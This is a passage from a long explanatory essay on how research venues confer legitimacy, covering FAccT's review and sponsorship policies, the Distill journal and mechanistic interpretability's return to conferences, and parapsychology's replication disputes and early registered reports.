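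Under either rule, publishing only an abstract makes the work harder to find. For non-archival papers, FAccT puts the title, authors and abstract in the proceedings, and adds a link to its website only if the authors send one. A reader who finds the abstract in the ACM Digital Library may have to search elsewhere for the paper, which may not be public yet. EC guarantees readers a link, but the guarantee can expire before an economics journal publishes the article.

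It is harder to estimate how many citations authors lose by choosing the non-archival option. Some readers will cite the abstract, others a preprint and others the journal article, and a citation database may count these separately. Comparing archival and non-archival papers would not settle the question, because authors who choose the non-archival option tend to come from fields with different citation habits. In one clear case of abstracts being overlooked, Laufer and colleagues used software to identify FAccT's main topics but gave it only the archival papers, leaving out the non-archival abstracts.

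Since 2026, researchers have also had a small financial reason to publish less than a full paper. The ACM now charges for full papers from institutions outside its open-access scheme. *Important Dates*, from the conversational interfaces conference ACM CUI, lists the 2026 price as $250 for members and $350 for others. Extended abstracts at EC are free.

### Revise and resubmit in 2026

In 2026 FAccT's programme chairs introduced a revise-and-resubmit option and published the results in FAccT (2026). The table's figures for rejected papers are calculated by subtraction and may include a few that authors withdrew.

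| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 985 |
| Rejected without review | 52 |
| Sent to reviewers | 933 |
| Accepted in the first round | 109 |
| Rejected in the first round | 520 |
| Asked to revise | 304 |
| Accepted after revision | 216 |
| Rejected after revision | 88 |
| Accepted in total | 325 |

The chairs accepted 11% of submissions in the first round and 33% in the end. The revision round accounts for only part of this increase, because without it the chairs would have accepted some of the 304 papers as they were. They reported accepting more papers than in earlier years and credited both better submissions and the new process, but it isn't possible to tell from their figures how much each contributed.

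FAccT's 33% acceptance rate was higher than the 25% to 27% at the mainstream machine learning conferences, but two thirds of the papers it accepted had to satisfy reviewers a second time.

The extra round added a lot of work for reviewers. Each of the 933 papers received three reviews, so FAccT's 640 reviewers averaged 4.4 papers each. If all three reviewers read the revised version of each of the 304 papers, that added 912 readings, about a third more, or 1.4 per person, in slightly over a week. The extra round may have saved work at other conferences, since authors usually submit rejected papers elsewhere, where they need new reviewers. If all 216 papers accepted after revision would otherwise have gone to another venue with three reviewers each, the extra round saved 648 reviews there. The true number is lower, because FAccT would have accepted some of these papers without the extra round.

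The chairs thought many papers had improved significantly. They also acknowledged that the tight schedule left some reviews with too little detail to help authors or area chairs. This is more harmful than usual in a revision process, because authors rely on the first review to decide what to change. A few reviewers and area chairs stopped responding, and the programme chairs had to find replacements.

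Some authors made every requested change and still had their papers rejected. The chairs explained that the changes were necessary for acceptance but not sufficient. A revision can make an existing problem more obvious or leave the paper less coherent. The rule is a reasonable way to keep standards up, but the 88 sets of authors had less than a month to do work that gained them nothing at FAccT.

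For 2027 the organisers have extended the whole process from 13 weeks to 20. Authors will have about five weeks to revise, up from three and a half, and almost eight weeks will pass between the revision deadline and the final decision. The chairs will also distinguish major from minor revisions. To find enough reviewers, FAccT requires every author to volunteer to review, and may reject a paper if its authors do not.

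At FAccT 2026, everyone whose paper was reviewed had three days to answer the reviews before the first decision. In 2027, authors will be able to reply only when they submit a revised paper. If reviewers misread a paper and the chairs reject it in the first round, the authors will have no chance to point out the mistake, and FAccT does not hear appeals.

Reviewers also had to handle suspected AI writing. FAccT bans text generated by a language model, although authors may use one to correct grammar if they disclose it. EC, another ACM conference, allows generated text if the authors disclose it and the ideas are their own. FAccT's stricter rule is harder to enforce, and its chairs found that some reviewers spent time looking for signs of AI instead of considering the argument. They recommended a systematic procedure for suspected cases.

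### What four years of papers showed

Laufer and colleagues studied the conference's first four years by reading and classifying its papers and by surveying people who had written, reviewed or organised for it. Fairness was a topic in 69% of the papers, accountability in 26% and transparency in 26%, and a paper could count under more than one heading. About 61% were broadly scientific or technical, and 10% were about law. Most work on fairness compared outcomes between social groups, and most work on accountability proposed audits or industry standards. Few papers examined how governments might regulate companies or enforce the rules.

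Many papers also relied on the same few sources of data. Of the 75 that used a ready-made dataset, 14 used one about adults' incomes and 13 used COMPAS, which concerns predictions of reoffending. Only 23 of all the papers used original data. A technique that looks fair on one of these datasets may behave differently when a bank or court uses it, and reviewers can learn little about that by checking the paper's calculations.

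The founders only partly succeeded in bringing disciplines together. In the survey, participants gave the conference an average of 3.95 out of 5 for exposing its members to ideas from other fields. They rated the effect of mixing disciplines on peer review lower, at an average of 3.11, close to the midpoint. Several suggested separate groups of reviewers for each kind of expertise. One participant objected that this would only recreate the divisions the conference was supposed to overcome.

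The survey is weak evidence of what members thought. Of the 918 people invited, 60 (6.5%) replied, and people with a complaint may have been more likely to answer. The invitation list also left out authors whose papers had been rejected, unless they had another role at the conference. The classification of papers is more reliable because it covers the whole record. Both the survey and the classification support the complaint that the conference had focused too much on technical fairness and too little on regulation.

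Some participants worried that a separate conference would isolate people who cared about values from the main body of computer scientists. Others thought junior researchers risked something by associating with it. These are worries about legitimacy, and a conference can sell all its tickets without resolving them. Laufer and colleagues' map of citations provides a little evidence against isolation. The most cited paper in its cluster on fairness and machine learning was by Hardt and colleagues, published at NIPS in 2016, so technical work at the mainstream conferences was still reaching people at FAccT. In the cluster on bias in computer vision, the most cited paper was "Gender Shades", from the first FAT*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru studied how accurately commercial software classified people's gender.

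FAccT has since moved further from pure machine learning. Of the 325 papers it accepted in 2026, 115 were mainly about evaluating systems and only 32 about building them. Law and policy accounted for 30, or 9%, close to the earlier share, although the categories differ. The 2027 call for papers excludes work on "purely hypothetical concerns" and work that does not engage deeply with the social side of computing. A paper that proves a new theorem about fairness but does not discuss its use would now be better suited to a machine learning conference.

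### Companies that pay for the conference

Google and Facebook helped pay for the first FAT*, and technology companies have remained important sponsors. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, argue that this sponsorship gives companies a reputation for ethics and discourages the conference from challenging them. They found that at least nine members of the steering committee listed technology companies as their affiliation, and that few organisers came from civil rights or activist groups.

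Their main example is "Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms", a paper by Christo Wilson of Northeastern University and seven others that FAccT published in 2021. It examined software that the company Pymetrics sold to employers for screening job applicants. Applicants complete a series of tasks, and a model scores them by how closely they resemble the employer's successful staff. Wilson's team tested the software against the four-fifths rule, an American guideline on discrimination in hiring, and found that it passed. The rule is that an employer should select people from every group at a rate at least 80% of the rate for the group it selects most often.

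Pymetrics had paid Northeastern for the audit and agreed its scope in advance. Four of the eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. Wilson had co-edited the first FAT* proceedings and was on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. The authors disclosed the payment and the limits on the audit in the published version. But reviewing was double-blind and FAccT did not require full funding disclosure at that stage, so the reviewers may not have known who had paid.

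Young and colleagues objected that the audit accepted a narrow definition of fairness, though they did not find an error in it. They also thought the authors would probably not have submitted it if the software had failed. This was a guess about one paper, but they supported it with evidence from medicine. Reviews of clinical trials have repeatedly found that company-funded studies tend to favour the sponsor's product, even when the methods are rigorous. Companies can produce this pattern by publishing selectively or interpreting results generously. If audits work the same way, the conference would publish a misleading collection however carefully reviewers checked each submission.

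Young and colleagues also argued that Pymetrics used the paper's acceptance to market its product as "independently audited". But the company post they cite is dated May 2020, and the conference did not publish the paper until 2021. On that evidence, the company was advertising the audit before FAccT had given it any approval. The acceptance may have made the claim more persuasive later, but Young and colleagues don't show that it did.

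Young and colleagues' wider claim of corporate capture is difficult to test. FAccT published their criticism in its proceedings, along with Laufer and colleagues' report of similar worries, which a conference controlled by companies seems unlikely to do. But Young and colleagues draw on scholars who think universities absorb criticism by publishing it, and on that view both publishing the criticism and rejecting it would be signs of capture. Their practical proposals are easier to assess. They asked the ACM to build a registry of research funding, and FAccT to give far more places to activists and people harmed by algorithms.

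### How the organisers responded

FAccT's 2021 policy, *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support*, already gave the conference some protection against interference by sponsors, who paid into a general fund and could not decide how the organisers spent it. In March 2021, the conference suspended Google's sponsorship. *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, describes this as a protest against Google's firing of two leading researchers on AI ethics. The organisers then revised the policy so that the steering committee had to approve sponsors.

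In 2022 the steering committee voted to reject sponsorship from both Google and Meta, yet FAccT accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company. Barocas and Hildebrandt, whom the executive committee had asked to review the policy, acknowledged that the committee might reject only companies that had been in the news, even if others were much the same. They still advised against detailed criteria. They thought that no list would cover every case, that committee members would have to argue over its wording, and that a sponsor that met the criteria could cite this as proof of good conduct.

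Their review also included the conference's accounts. FAccT's income in 2022 was $775,000. Sponsors provided $365,000, of which $260,000 (71%) came from companies and the rest from foundations. Barocas and Hildebrandt estimated that without sponsors, registration fees would have fallen almost $200,000 short of the essential costs, although the shortfall calculated from the costs they list is about $150,000.

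The companies' $260,000 was nearly equal to the $270,000 that FAccT spent on travel support, accessibility grants, a diversity scholars' programme and a community keynote. Young and colleagues wanted more activists and fewer corporate sponsors, but unless the conference replaced the sponsors' money, it could lose the funds that help activists attend. Foundations could provide that money, but Barocas and Hildebrandt pointed out that FAccT would then be competing for grants with the civil society groups it wanted to include.

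Barocas, who had helped start FAT/ML, worked at Microsoft Research by then, and the review describes him as "himself conflicted". Microsoft had seven of the 72 steering committee members, more than any other company. Barocas and Hildebrandt recommended limiting each organisation to two members. They also proposed that no sponsor should provide more than 20% of sponsorship income, that registration fees should cover the essential costs, and that committee members should not vote on their own employers or funders, or on direct competitors.

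The organisers adopted some of this. The current policy on FAccT's website recommends a disclaimer that accepting money does not imply endorsement. Two objections from steering committee members are enough to force a vote on a sponsor. General chairs present a projected budget at the conference's town hall meeting, a practice already in the 2023 policy. They later share the final figures on the conference's Slack, a members' chat service. Barocas and Hildebrandt had wanted the budget published online with the amount from each sponsor. The current policy does not mention the 20% limit or stop people from voting on their own employers.

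The organisers also introduced disclosure rules for individuals. From April 2022, members of the executive committee had to publish their funding and declare that no employer or funder had told them how to act. Authors at that year's conference had to disclose their funding in more detail, and could describe what a funder had done at each stage of the research.

Disclosure of competing interests helps FAccT's readers more than its reviewers. For 2026, the conference told authors to leave any such statement out of the version they submitted, because it could identify them. If a company pays for an audit of its own product and the audit is submitted to FAccT, the reviewers may not learn about the payment until after they have accepted the paper.

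## Neural network interpretability: Distill, company websites and the return to conferences

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network turns its input into an answer. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it, but there may be billions, none of them labeled. Researchers therefore rely heavily on pictures, and some wanted to let readers change an input and watch the network respond, which is impossible in the PDF files that conferences publish. In 2017 a group of them launched Distill, a peer-reviewed journal that existed only on the web. After it closed, much of the best-known work appeared on a company's website, and the researchers who followed had to return to conferences.

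### A journal for interactive articles

Shan Carter and Chris Olah of Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, started Distill with OpenAI, DeepMind, YC Research and others. They announced it on 20 March 2017 in a post titled *Distill* (Carter and Olah, 2017). OpenAI and DeepMind also each had a researcher on the steering committee, according to the companies' own posts of the same title (OpenAI, 2017; DeepMind). Nielsen (2017), in another launch essay called *Distill*, described the ideal article as a single environment combining explanation, code, data and interactive graphics.

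The founders believed researchers avoided this kind of work because they got no credit for it. Someone who built an interactive explanation often had to write a conventional "proxy paper" as well. On its home page, Distill offered "legitimacy for non-traditional research artifacts".

The editors gave Distill the usual features of an academic journal. They obtained an ISSN, the serial number that libraries use for periodicals, and gave each article a DOI, a permanent identifier. Google Scholar indexed the articles. The editors also refused work substantially similar to anything formally published elsewhere, because they didn't want people to see Distill as a home for blog posts that accompanied arXiv papers. This rule made submitting riskier for authors, who had to choose between Distill and a conference that employers already knew.

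Distill's *Publishing in the Distill Research Journal* sets out three stages of review. An editor first took one to four weeks to decide whether a submission was suitable. Outside reviewers then spent one to three months judging whether it advanced the field's discussion, whether it was outstandingly clear, and whether the authors reported their results accurately and admitted weaknesses. After publication, any reader could raise an objection, and if the authors ignored a serious one, the editors could display it in the article's margin. All of this took place on GitHub, a website for sharing code and tracking errors, and the reviews of published articles were public. Editors could not handle their own submissions and had to find a temporary "acting editor" from outside the team.

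The Distill Prize, legally separate from the journal, offered $10,000 for clear explanations of machine learning. Olah, Greg Brockman, Jeff Dean, DeepMind and the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project provided $125,000, enough for twelve awards, according to Distill's terms for the prize. The first round drew 59 submissions, including lecture series many hours long that the organisers had no good way to assess. They had aimed to choose a winner by the end of February 2018 but still hadn't done so by August.

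That month, Distill's editors reported in *Distill Update 2018* that they had published 12 papers, which had drawn over a million readers and averaged 23 citations each. They calculated that this average would put Distill in the top 2% of indexed journals, but conceded that the comparison was somewhat unfair, since a journal that publishes very few papers can more easily limit itself to influential ones.

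### Why the editors stopped

Few researchers could both do the science and design an interactive article, so Distill's editors taught authors, sometimes spending 20 to 80 hours on one article. The editors were volunteers with other jobs. They also had to accept or reject articles by the people they had been helping, and found this so difficult that some authors waited a long time for a decision. In 2018 they removed mentoring from the official process and set rules for appointing acting editors.

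These changes weren't enough. On 2 July 2021, the editorial team announced a one-year pause in *Distill Hiatus*, and the pause became indefinite. Several volunteers had burned out. Articles still needed a lot of work, and reviewing had become about as slow as at an ordinary journal. The editors were among the few people who liked writing interactive articles, so they wrote a good share of Distill's, and critics accused them of using the journal to promote themselves. To avoid this impression, they had held back several of their own articles that they thought readers would have found valuable.

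Distill's editors had also stopped believing that a journal could win legitimacy for unusual work. In their experience, open-minded institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones did not, even if it was in a peer-reviewed journal. They gave no data for this, and Distill published too few papers to provide much, but a comparison with JMLR makes it plausible. JMLR changed who owned a journal and who could read it, but its articles looked like any others, so a dean could count them as ordinary publications. Evaluators of Distill articles had to accept both a new journal and a new kind of article.

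The editors thought that most authors could now publish for themselves. Distill's template was free, and the researcher David Ha had already used it to give papers their own websites. The editors agreed that journal review could filter out weak papers, get junior researchers feedback and perhaps make publishing fairer, but they doubted that it caught many errors. Reviewers had put in far more effort when Distill published discussions of particular articles, because they thought the paper mattered and other people would see their work. The editors wanted to concentrate reviewing on important or controversial papers. For most other papers, authors could ask colleagues for comments, which is easier for someone at a leading laboratory than for a student who knows nobody there.

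### From Distill to Anthropic's website

The work that gave mechanistic interpretability its name began in Distill, where Olah and other researchers at OpenAI published a series called the Circuits thread from March 2020 to April 2021. They searched image-classifying networks for circuits, small groups of connected components that together do a recognisable job. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace what happened next from the perspective of natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They explain that Olah coined the term to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. They also call the Circuits thread "a series of blogposts", which suggests that Distill's ISSN and DOIs did little to make even well-informed colleagues see it as a journal.

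Some of the researchers moved to Anthropic, an AI company, and in 2021 started the Transformer Circuits Thread on a separate website. It covered language models, most of which use a design called the transformer. The articles were still long and interactive, but no independent editor could reject them.

One of the best known, from 2022, is about induction heads. An attention head is a component that lets a language model draw on earlier parts of a text. When A appears again in a text where it was earlier followed by B, an induction head finds what followed the first A and makes the model more likely to predict B. The paper proposed that these heads are responsible for much of in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it processes more of a text.

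Before publishing, they corresponded in detail with 14 other researchers. They also borrowed from Distill's discussion articles, inviting outsiders who were studying induction heads to write comments that were published with the article. Adam Scherlis reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found the heads in small two-layer models. Redwood's researchers replaced a head's attention with a simplified version of what the head was supposed to do and measured how much of its contribution they recovered. They recovered 99% for the head that looks at the previous word, which induction heads rely on, and about 65% for the induction head itself, plus another 10% when they included longer matches. Tom Lieberum, a master's student in Amsterdam, found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two publicly available groups of models.

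The comments were better than ordinary peer review in one respect, because conference referees rarely repeat an experiment. Readers could also see from Redwood's 65% how incomplete the simple description was. However, the authors had chosen the commenters themselves, and neither comment tested the claim about in-context learning in large models. The authors had removed heads one at a time only in small models, because this measurement took the most computation, so their evidence for large models was less direct. They acknowledged this, but a referee could have insisted on a narrower claim. At ICML in 2026, other researchers reported that interfering with the formation of induction heads also changed in-context learning, and presented this as direct causal evidence for the hypothesis.

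Readers have to rely heavily on the authors' reputation for most articles on the site. This is reasonable for a team with a good record, but an unknown researcher can't publish in the same way and expect the same attention. Anthropic's team gives readers some help in judging how finished a result is. Its *Circuits Updates* (2024), for example, asks readers to treat a set of short notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

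Researchers who published on their company's website also lost Distill's neutrality. In Distill, authors from different institutions could publish together without one institution appearing to own the work. A company may also have reasons to hold back a result. In *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published by the AI news site Transformer, a former OpenAI employee recalls that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts before release, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances rather than rigour.

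### A method with several names

Self-publishing authors also had no referee to point out earlier work. When Olah's group turned from images to language in 2021, NLP researchers had been studying the insides of language models for about five years. They had founded the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and the first interpretability track at a major NLP conference came in July 2020, according to a timeline by Wiegreffe (2024).

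Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, or even machine learning, and worried that language models could threaten human existence. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that until mid-2023 the newcomers mostly shared results on blogs, in chat groups, at invitation-only workshops and on forums such as LessWrong. Some argued against publishing at all, in case their findings helped others build dangerous systems. NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing old tools. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, objected that one paper ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better methods for comparison.

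Suppose, for example, that a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on the first prompt but replaces one component's output with that component's output from the second. If the answer changes to "Rome", the component probably carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions or where that landmark is.

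In a popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, credited this method to a paper usually called ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published that year. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that groups led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger had each applied it to neural networks in 2020.

The different names made the connection easy to miss. Vig's group used the term causal mediation analysis, Geiger's called the swap an interchange intervention, and Meng's called its version causal tracing. Vig's group studied gender bias in GPT-2 and found that a small part of the network accounted for most of the effect. Geiger's group tested whether a model had learned how negation changes what follows from a sentence, and concluded that it partly had. Meng's group scrambled the name of a sentence's subject, then restored the model's original internal values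 a few at a time to see which brought back the right answer. The group traced factual recall mainly to the model's middle layers and used that finding to edit individual facts.

ROME contained new results, but its basic operation was two years old. Meng's group cited Vig's paper, but Nanda's guide, which no referee had checked, left out the credit. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the reading lists in popular tutorials often start with papers from 2021 or 2022, so a student could learn the method without hearing about its earlier uses.

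This matters for rigour because the older literature also recorded earlier mistakes. NLP researchers had often used probes, simple programs trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal state. By 2019 they had found that, without proper controls, many probes appeared to extract more information from random values than from a trained network. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that newer methods have inherited many of the problems with probes. Researchers who read only work from 2021 onward may repeat the same mistakes.

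Nanda's guide defended the separate label by saying that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. That is a weak argument when the methods are the same, and it led Nanda, oddly, to class activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, which uses it. The newcomers had better arguments. Olah had named the field in the context of computer vision, where its approach was new. They had also made discoveries, and Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies by explaining how pairs of heads interact.

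Practical obstacles also kept the groups apart. The preprint rules of the main NLP society, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), discouraged newcomers from submitting papers. The ACL changed these rules in 2024. Many NLP researchers didn't know about the forums, and the newcomers may have taken their absence for a lack of interest. But on a panel at BlackboxNLP in 2023, Nanda conceded that the newcomers had not tried to publish at specialist NLP venues as they had at general machine learning conferences.

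The newcomers attracted so many students and so much grant money that NLP researchers increasingly called their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with making the whole field popular and want the two groups to work together.

### Back to the conferences

Some mechanistic interpretability papers had appeared at mainstream conferences by 2023, and the field held its first workshop at such a conference in July 2024, at ICML in Vienna. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, Nanda (2024) called the workshop a "lagging indicator" that the field was gaining legitimacy. Kuhn would also have expected legitimacy to come before the workshop. The organisers also hoped to recruit people and share progress, benefits that Frickel and Gross would expect.

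The organisers of the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) made some effort to repair relations with NLP researchers. Geiger was one of the organisers, and Saphra sat on the panel. On the workshop's website, the organisers acknowledged that people in industry and academia often worked separately and used different terms. They listed interchange interventions, causal tracing and path patching as forms of activation patching, and cited Vig's and Geiger's papers. Reviewing was double-blind and papers were non-archival.

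The workshop grew very quickly. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) gives the numbers of submissions, and the other details come from the organisers.

| Workshop | Submissions | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | 143 | 93 papers accepted |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 320 | over 600 people attended |
| ICML 2026 | 801 | about 200 places for posters in the room |

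BlackboxNLP (2025) received 99 submissions, less than a third as many as the NeurIPS workshop that year. It accepted 28 full papers and 26 non-archival abstracts.

In 2026 the organisers of the mechanistic interpretability workshop accepted some good papers as virtual posters because the venue had no room for them. They also welcomed papers that the main ICML conference had already accepted, which the 2024 workshop would have refused. Researchers who submitted these papers already had a publication and came to reach the workshop's audience.

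Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, who chaired the programme in 2026, read some abstracts three times without understanding what they claimed. They rejected 59 submissions before review for incomprehensible abstracts or blatantly invented references. Single-author papers had risen from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24%, and one person was first author of six. The chairs ran all submissions through Pangram's AI-text detector, which assesses the style of the writing rather than the soundness of the research. Heavily flagged papers were much less likely to be accepted, and over 90% of spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged.

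The reviews were a bigger worry for rigour, since the detector classified 17% of them as entirely AI-generated. Among 24 heavily AI-written papers that had received both AI-written and human reviews, the AI-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. If more reviewers use chatbots to write their reviews, the workshop may find it harder to keep out poor AI-written papers. The chairs suggested publishing the authors' names on rejected submissions to make people more careful. ICLR already does this, but it hasn't stopped the flood of submissions there.

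Interpretability papers also appear regularly in the main conference programmes, including papers that criticise the field's own methods. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. Anthropic's self-published work on these tools in 2023 inspired many others to study them. In 2025 Patrick Leask and Noura Al Moubayed presented "Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" at ICLR, according to AI Forensics' *Mechanistic Interpretability*. The NLP workshop BlackboxNLP also lists a test for comparing sparse autoencoders among its *Accepted Papers*. In 2026 ICML accepted a method for interpreting transformers by Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak as a spotlight paper, placing it in the top 2.2% of submissions, according to Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026).

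University researchers now use the newcomers' name for their own meetings. Boston University hosted the third New England Mechanistic Interpretability (NEMI) workshop in August 2026. Four professors have organised a seminar titled *Mechanistic Interpretation of Generative AI Models* for October 2027 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings.

The field has gained acceptance, but its researchers still disagree about what it should try to do. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the 2026 meeting described in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* partly as a debate between ambitious and pragmatic approaches. Roughly, the ambitious approach tries to reverse-engineer whole networks, while the pragmatic one looks for whatever helps with a particular problem. Transformer had reported that Google DeepMind was effectively pulling back from some of its mechanistic work, in an article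 mainly about the wider isolation of AI safety research.

Important work still appears outside conferences. Anthropic published its 2025 articles on circuit tracing, a way to map the steps a language model takes to reach an answer, in the Transformer Circuits Thread. The interpretability company Goodfire repeated part of that work and published *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* on its own website. In 2026 Arditi and colleagues posted their study of the workshop on a personal website and on LessWrong. In the LessWrong comments, someone who helps run TMLR replied that the journal's single-author submissions had increased thirteenfold in a year. TMLR now limits sole authors to two submissions a year, or four if they are active reviewers or editors.

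## Parapsychology, memetics and AGI research: fields whose own venues did not bring acceptance

Interpretability researchers gained acceptance despite losing their journal. Parapsychologists, who study alleged psychic abilities, have had journals and a professional society for decades, yet most academic psychologists still doubt that such abilities exist. Memetics, the attempt to explain culture by the spread of copied ideas, had a peer-reviewed journal for eight years and then faded. Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, have held their own conference since 2008. Their aim became respectable, but mostly through work published elsewhere.

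### Parapsychology and the AAAS

In the 1930s J. B. Rhine ran a laboratory at Duke University where people tried to guess the symbols on hidden cards. Older societies for psychical research had mostly collected reports of mediums and apparitions, while Rhine wanted controlled experiments and statistics. He and the psychologist William McDougall started the *Journal of Parapsychology* in 1937. In 1957 Rhine prompted the founding of the Parapsychological Association, which aimed to advance parapsychology as a science and connect its findings with those of other sciences.

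In 1969 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the country's main general scientific society, admitted the Parapsychological Association as an affiliate. The anthropologist Margaret Mead spoke in its favour, pointing out that parapsychologists used the standard safeguards of experimental science. In 1979 the physicist John Wheeler called on the AAAS to expel the association, complaining that parapsychologists had no solid results and that the affiliation made them look respectable. The association was still an affiliate in 2019.

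Mead judged parapsychologists by their methods, but Wheeler judged them by their findings. Affiliation could certify only the methods, so it gave those who agreed with Wheeler no reason to change their minds.

Parapsychologists and their critics also both used the publication record as evidence. Collins and Pinch (1979), in *The construction of the paranormal*, distinguish the formal part of science, such as experiments and journal articles, from the informal part, such as gossip, fundraising and popular writing. Officially, only the formal part decides what is true, so parapsychologists ran controlled experiments and tried to publish them in respected journals. An editor who thought psychic powers impossible could reject the papers. Critics could then cite their absence from those journals as a sign that the field had found nothing, while parapsychologists could cite it as a sign of prejudice.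 Counting publications could not settle the dispute, because an editor may reject a paper out of prejudice and the paper may still be wrong.

### Bem's nine experiments

In 2011 the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, one of psychology's leading journals, published a parapsychological paper by Daryl Bem, a well-known social psychologist at Cornell University. Its nine experiments seemed to show people responding to events that had not yet happened.

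In the first experiment, participants saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the correct side at random only after they had guessed, so they should have been right half the time. When the picture was erotic, they were right 53.1% of the time (p = 0.01). Chance alone would produce a result this extreme about once in a hundred experiments. With other pictures, participants did no better than chance.

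Critics objected that Bem had not set a detailed analysis plan in advance. They suspected that the paper reported data selectively and presented patterns found afterwards as predictions. A researcher with enough freedom to choose what to analyse and report can find a statistically significant result in random numbers.

The first replications were small. In *Failing the Future*, Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012) repeated another of the nine experiments, in which practising some words after a memory test supposedly improved performance on the test. They registered their plans beforehand, ran the experiment three times with 150 participants in all, and found no evidence of the effect (combined p = 0.83). The journal that had published Bem's paper declined to consider theirs because it did not publish straightforward replications.

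A small failed replication did not convince parapsychologists, who could point to a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that favoured Bem. For *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (2023), Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues therefore asked both camps to agree on a test before anyone ran it. A panel of 15 experts who accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 who rejected it agreed on a protocol for the curtain experiment after two rounds of review. Laboratories in several countries sent each guess straight to a public archive, where nobody could alter it unnoticed, and outside auditors monitored the work. Participants guessed correctly 49.89% of the time.

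Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, used the same procedures in three further studies with 26,483 participants. The first found 49.48% correct guesses for erotic pictures, slightly below chance, so they predicted that a larger study would also find a below-chance rate. The second study found 49.65% over 127,000 trials (p = 0.013), as predicted. The third found 50.07% over 217,800 trials. If they had stopped after the second, they could have published a psychic effect confirmed by a preregistered study. They think a statistical fluke or some other product of the method is the more plausible explanation.

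Publication in a prestigious journal did little for parapsychology's legitimacy. *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False*, an article sympathetic to parapsychology, quotes another writer's observation that Bem's finding persuaded very few scientists but made people mistrust psychologists' methods, because many psychologists used the same procedures. A venue's prestige can help a plausible claim, but publishing a sufficiently implausible one can damage the venue's reputation. In this case, readers who were sure that people cannot see the future concluded that the journal's standards were too weak.

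### Registered reports

Psychologists' main response was to have researchers commit to a plan before seeing the results. In a registered report, researchers first write the rationale, hypotheses, methods and planned analyses. Reviewers assess this plan before the experiment is run, when they can still improve it. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the outcome, so researchers gain nothing by searching for a significant result.

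The neuroscience journal *Cortex* adopted the format in 2013, after Chris Chambers joined its editorial board. By 2019 more than a hundred journals offered it. Bem's paper contributed to this change, as did psychologists' failure to replicate several well-regarded findings unrelated to psychic powers.

Parapsychologists had tried nearly the same thing almost forty years earlier. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, report that Martin Johnson, a professor of parapsychology at Utrecht, proposed in 1974 that editors accept studies before the experimenter collected any data. Johnson and Sybo Schouten then founded the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which from 1976 gave priority to papers that followed this policy. The rules were looser than today's, as the editors did not review a paper again once it was finished. They also apparently did not keep the original plans,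 so nobody can check whether authors followed them.

Wiseman and colleagues compared 25 papers that the journal had accepted in advance with 35 that it had not. They counted how many of the hypotheses the authors had confirmed with a statistically significant result:

| Parapsychology studies | Planned in advance | Not planned in advance |
|---|---|---|
| *European Journal of Parapsychology*, 1976–1993 | 8.4% of 131 | 28.4% of 232 |
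| Edinburgh registry and comparison journals, 2012–2025 | 16% of 100 | 46.6% of 204 |

The second row comes from Wiseman and Watt's *Study preregistration* (2026). They examined a registry at the University of Edinburgh whose administrators check each plan, ask for changes to almost every one and then publish it permanently. Researchers chose whether to register, so more careful researchers may have registered more often. But the same pattern appears in mainstream psychology. In one comparison that Wiseman and Watt cite, 44% of preregistered studies had a significant result, compared with 96% of the others.

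If psychic powers don't exist and researchers use the usual threshold, about 5% of tests should succeed by luck. The 8.4% in the first row is compatible with that, given the small sample. The 16% in the second row is higher than expected from luck. Wiseman and Watt warn that registration does not remove other faults, such as poor randomisation or participants picking up ordinary clues. Only 38 of the 53 confirmatory studies in the registry had posted results, and the other 15 may have been less successful.

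A little-known parapsychology journal was decades ahead of *Cortex* in its procedures for catching false positives, but it gained almost nothing from this outside its own field. Historical accounts of registered reports usually started with similar proposals from mainstream psychologists, which psychology journals had also ignored. A field can therefore have unusually rigorous rules and no legitimacy. Such rules may even make acceptance harder to win, because they remove the positive results that might have attracted attention.

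### How parapsychologists explain their position

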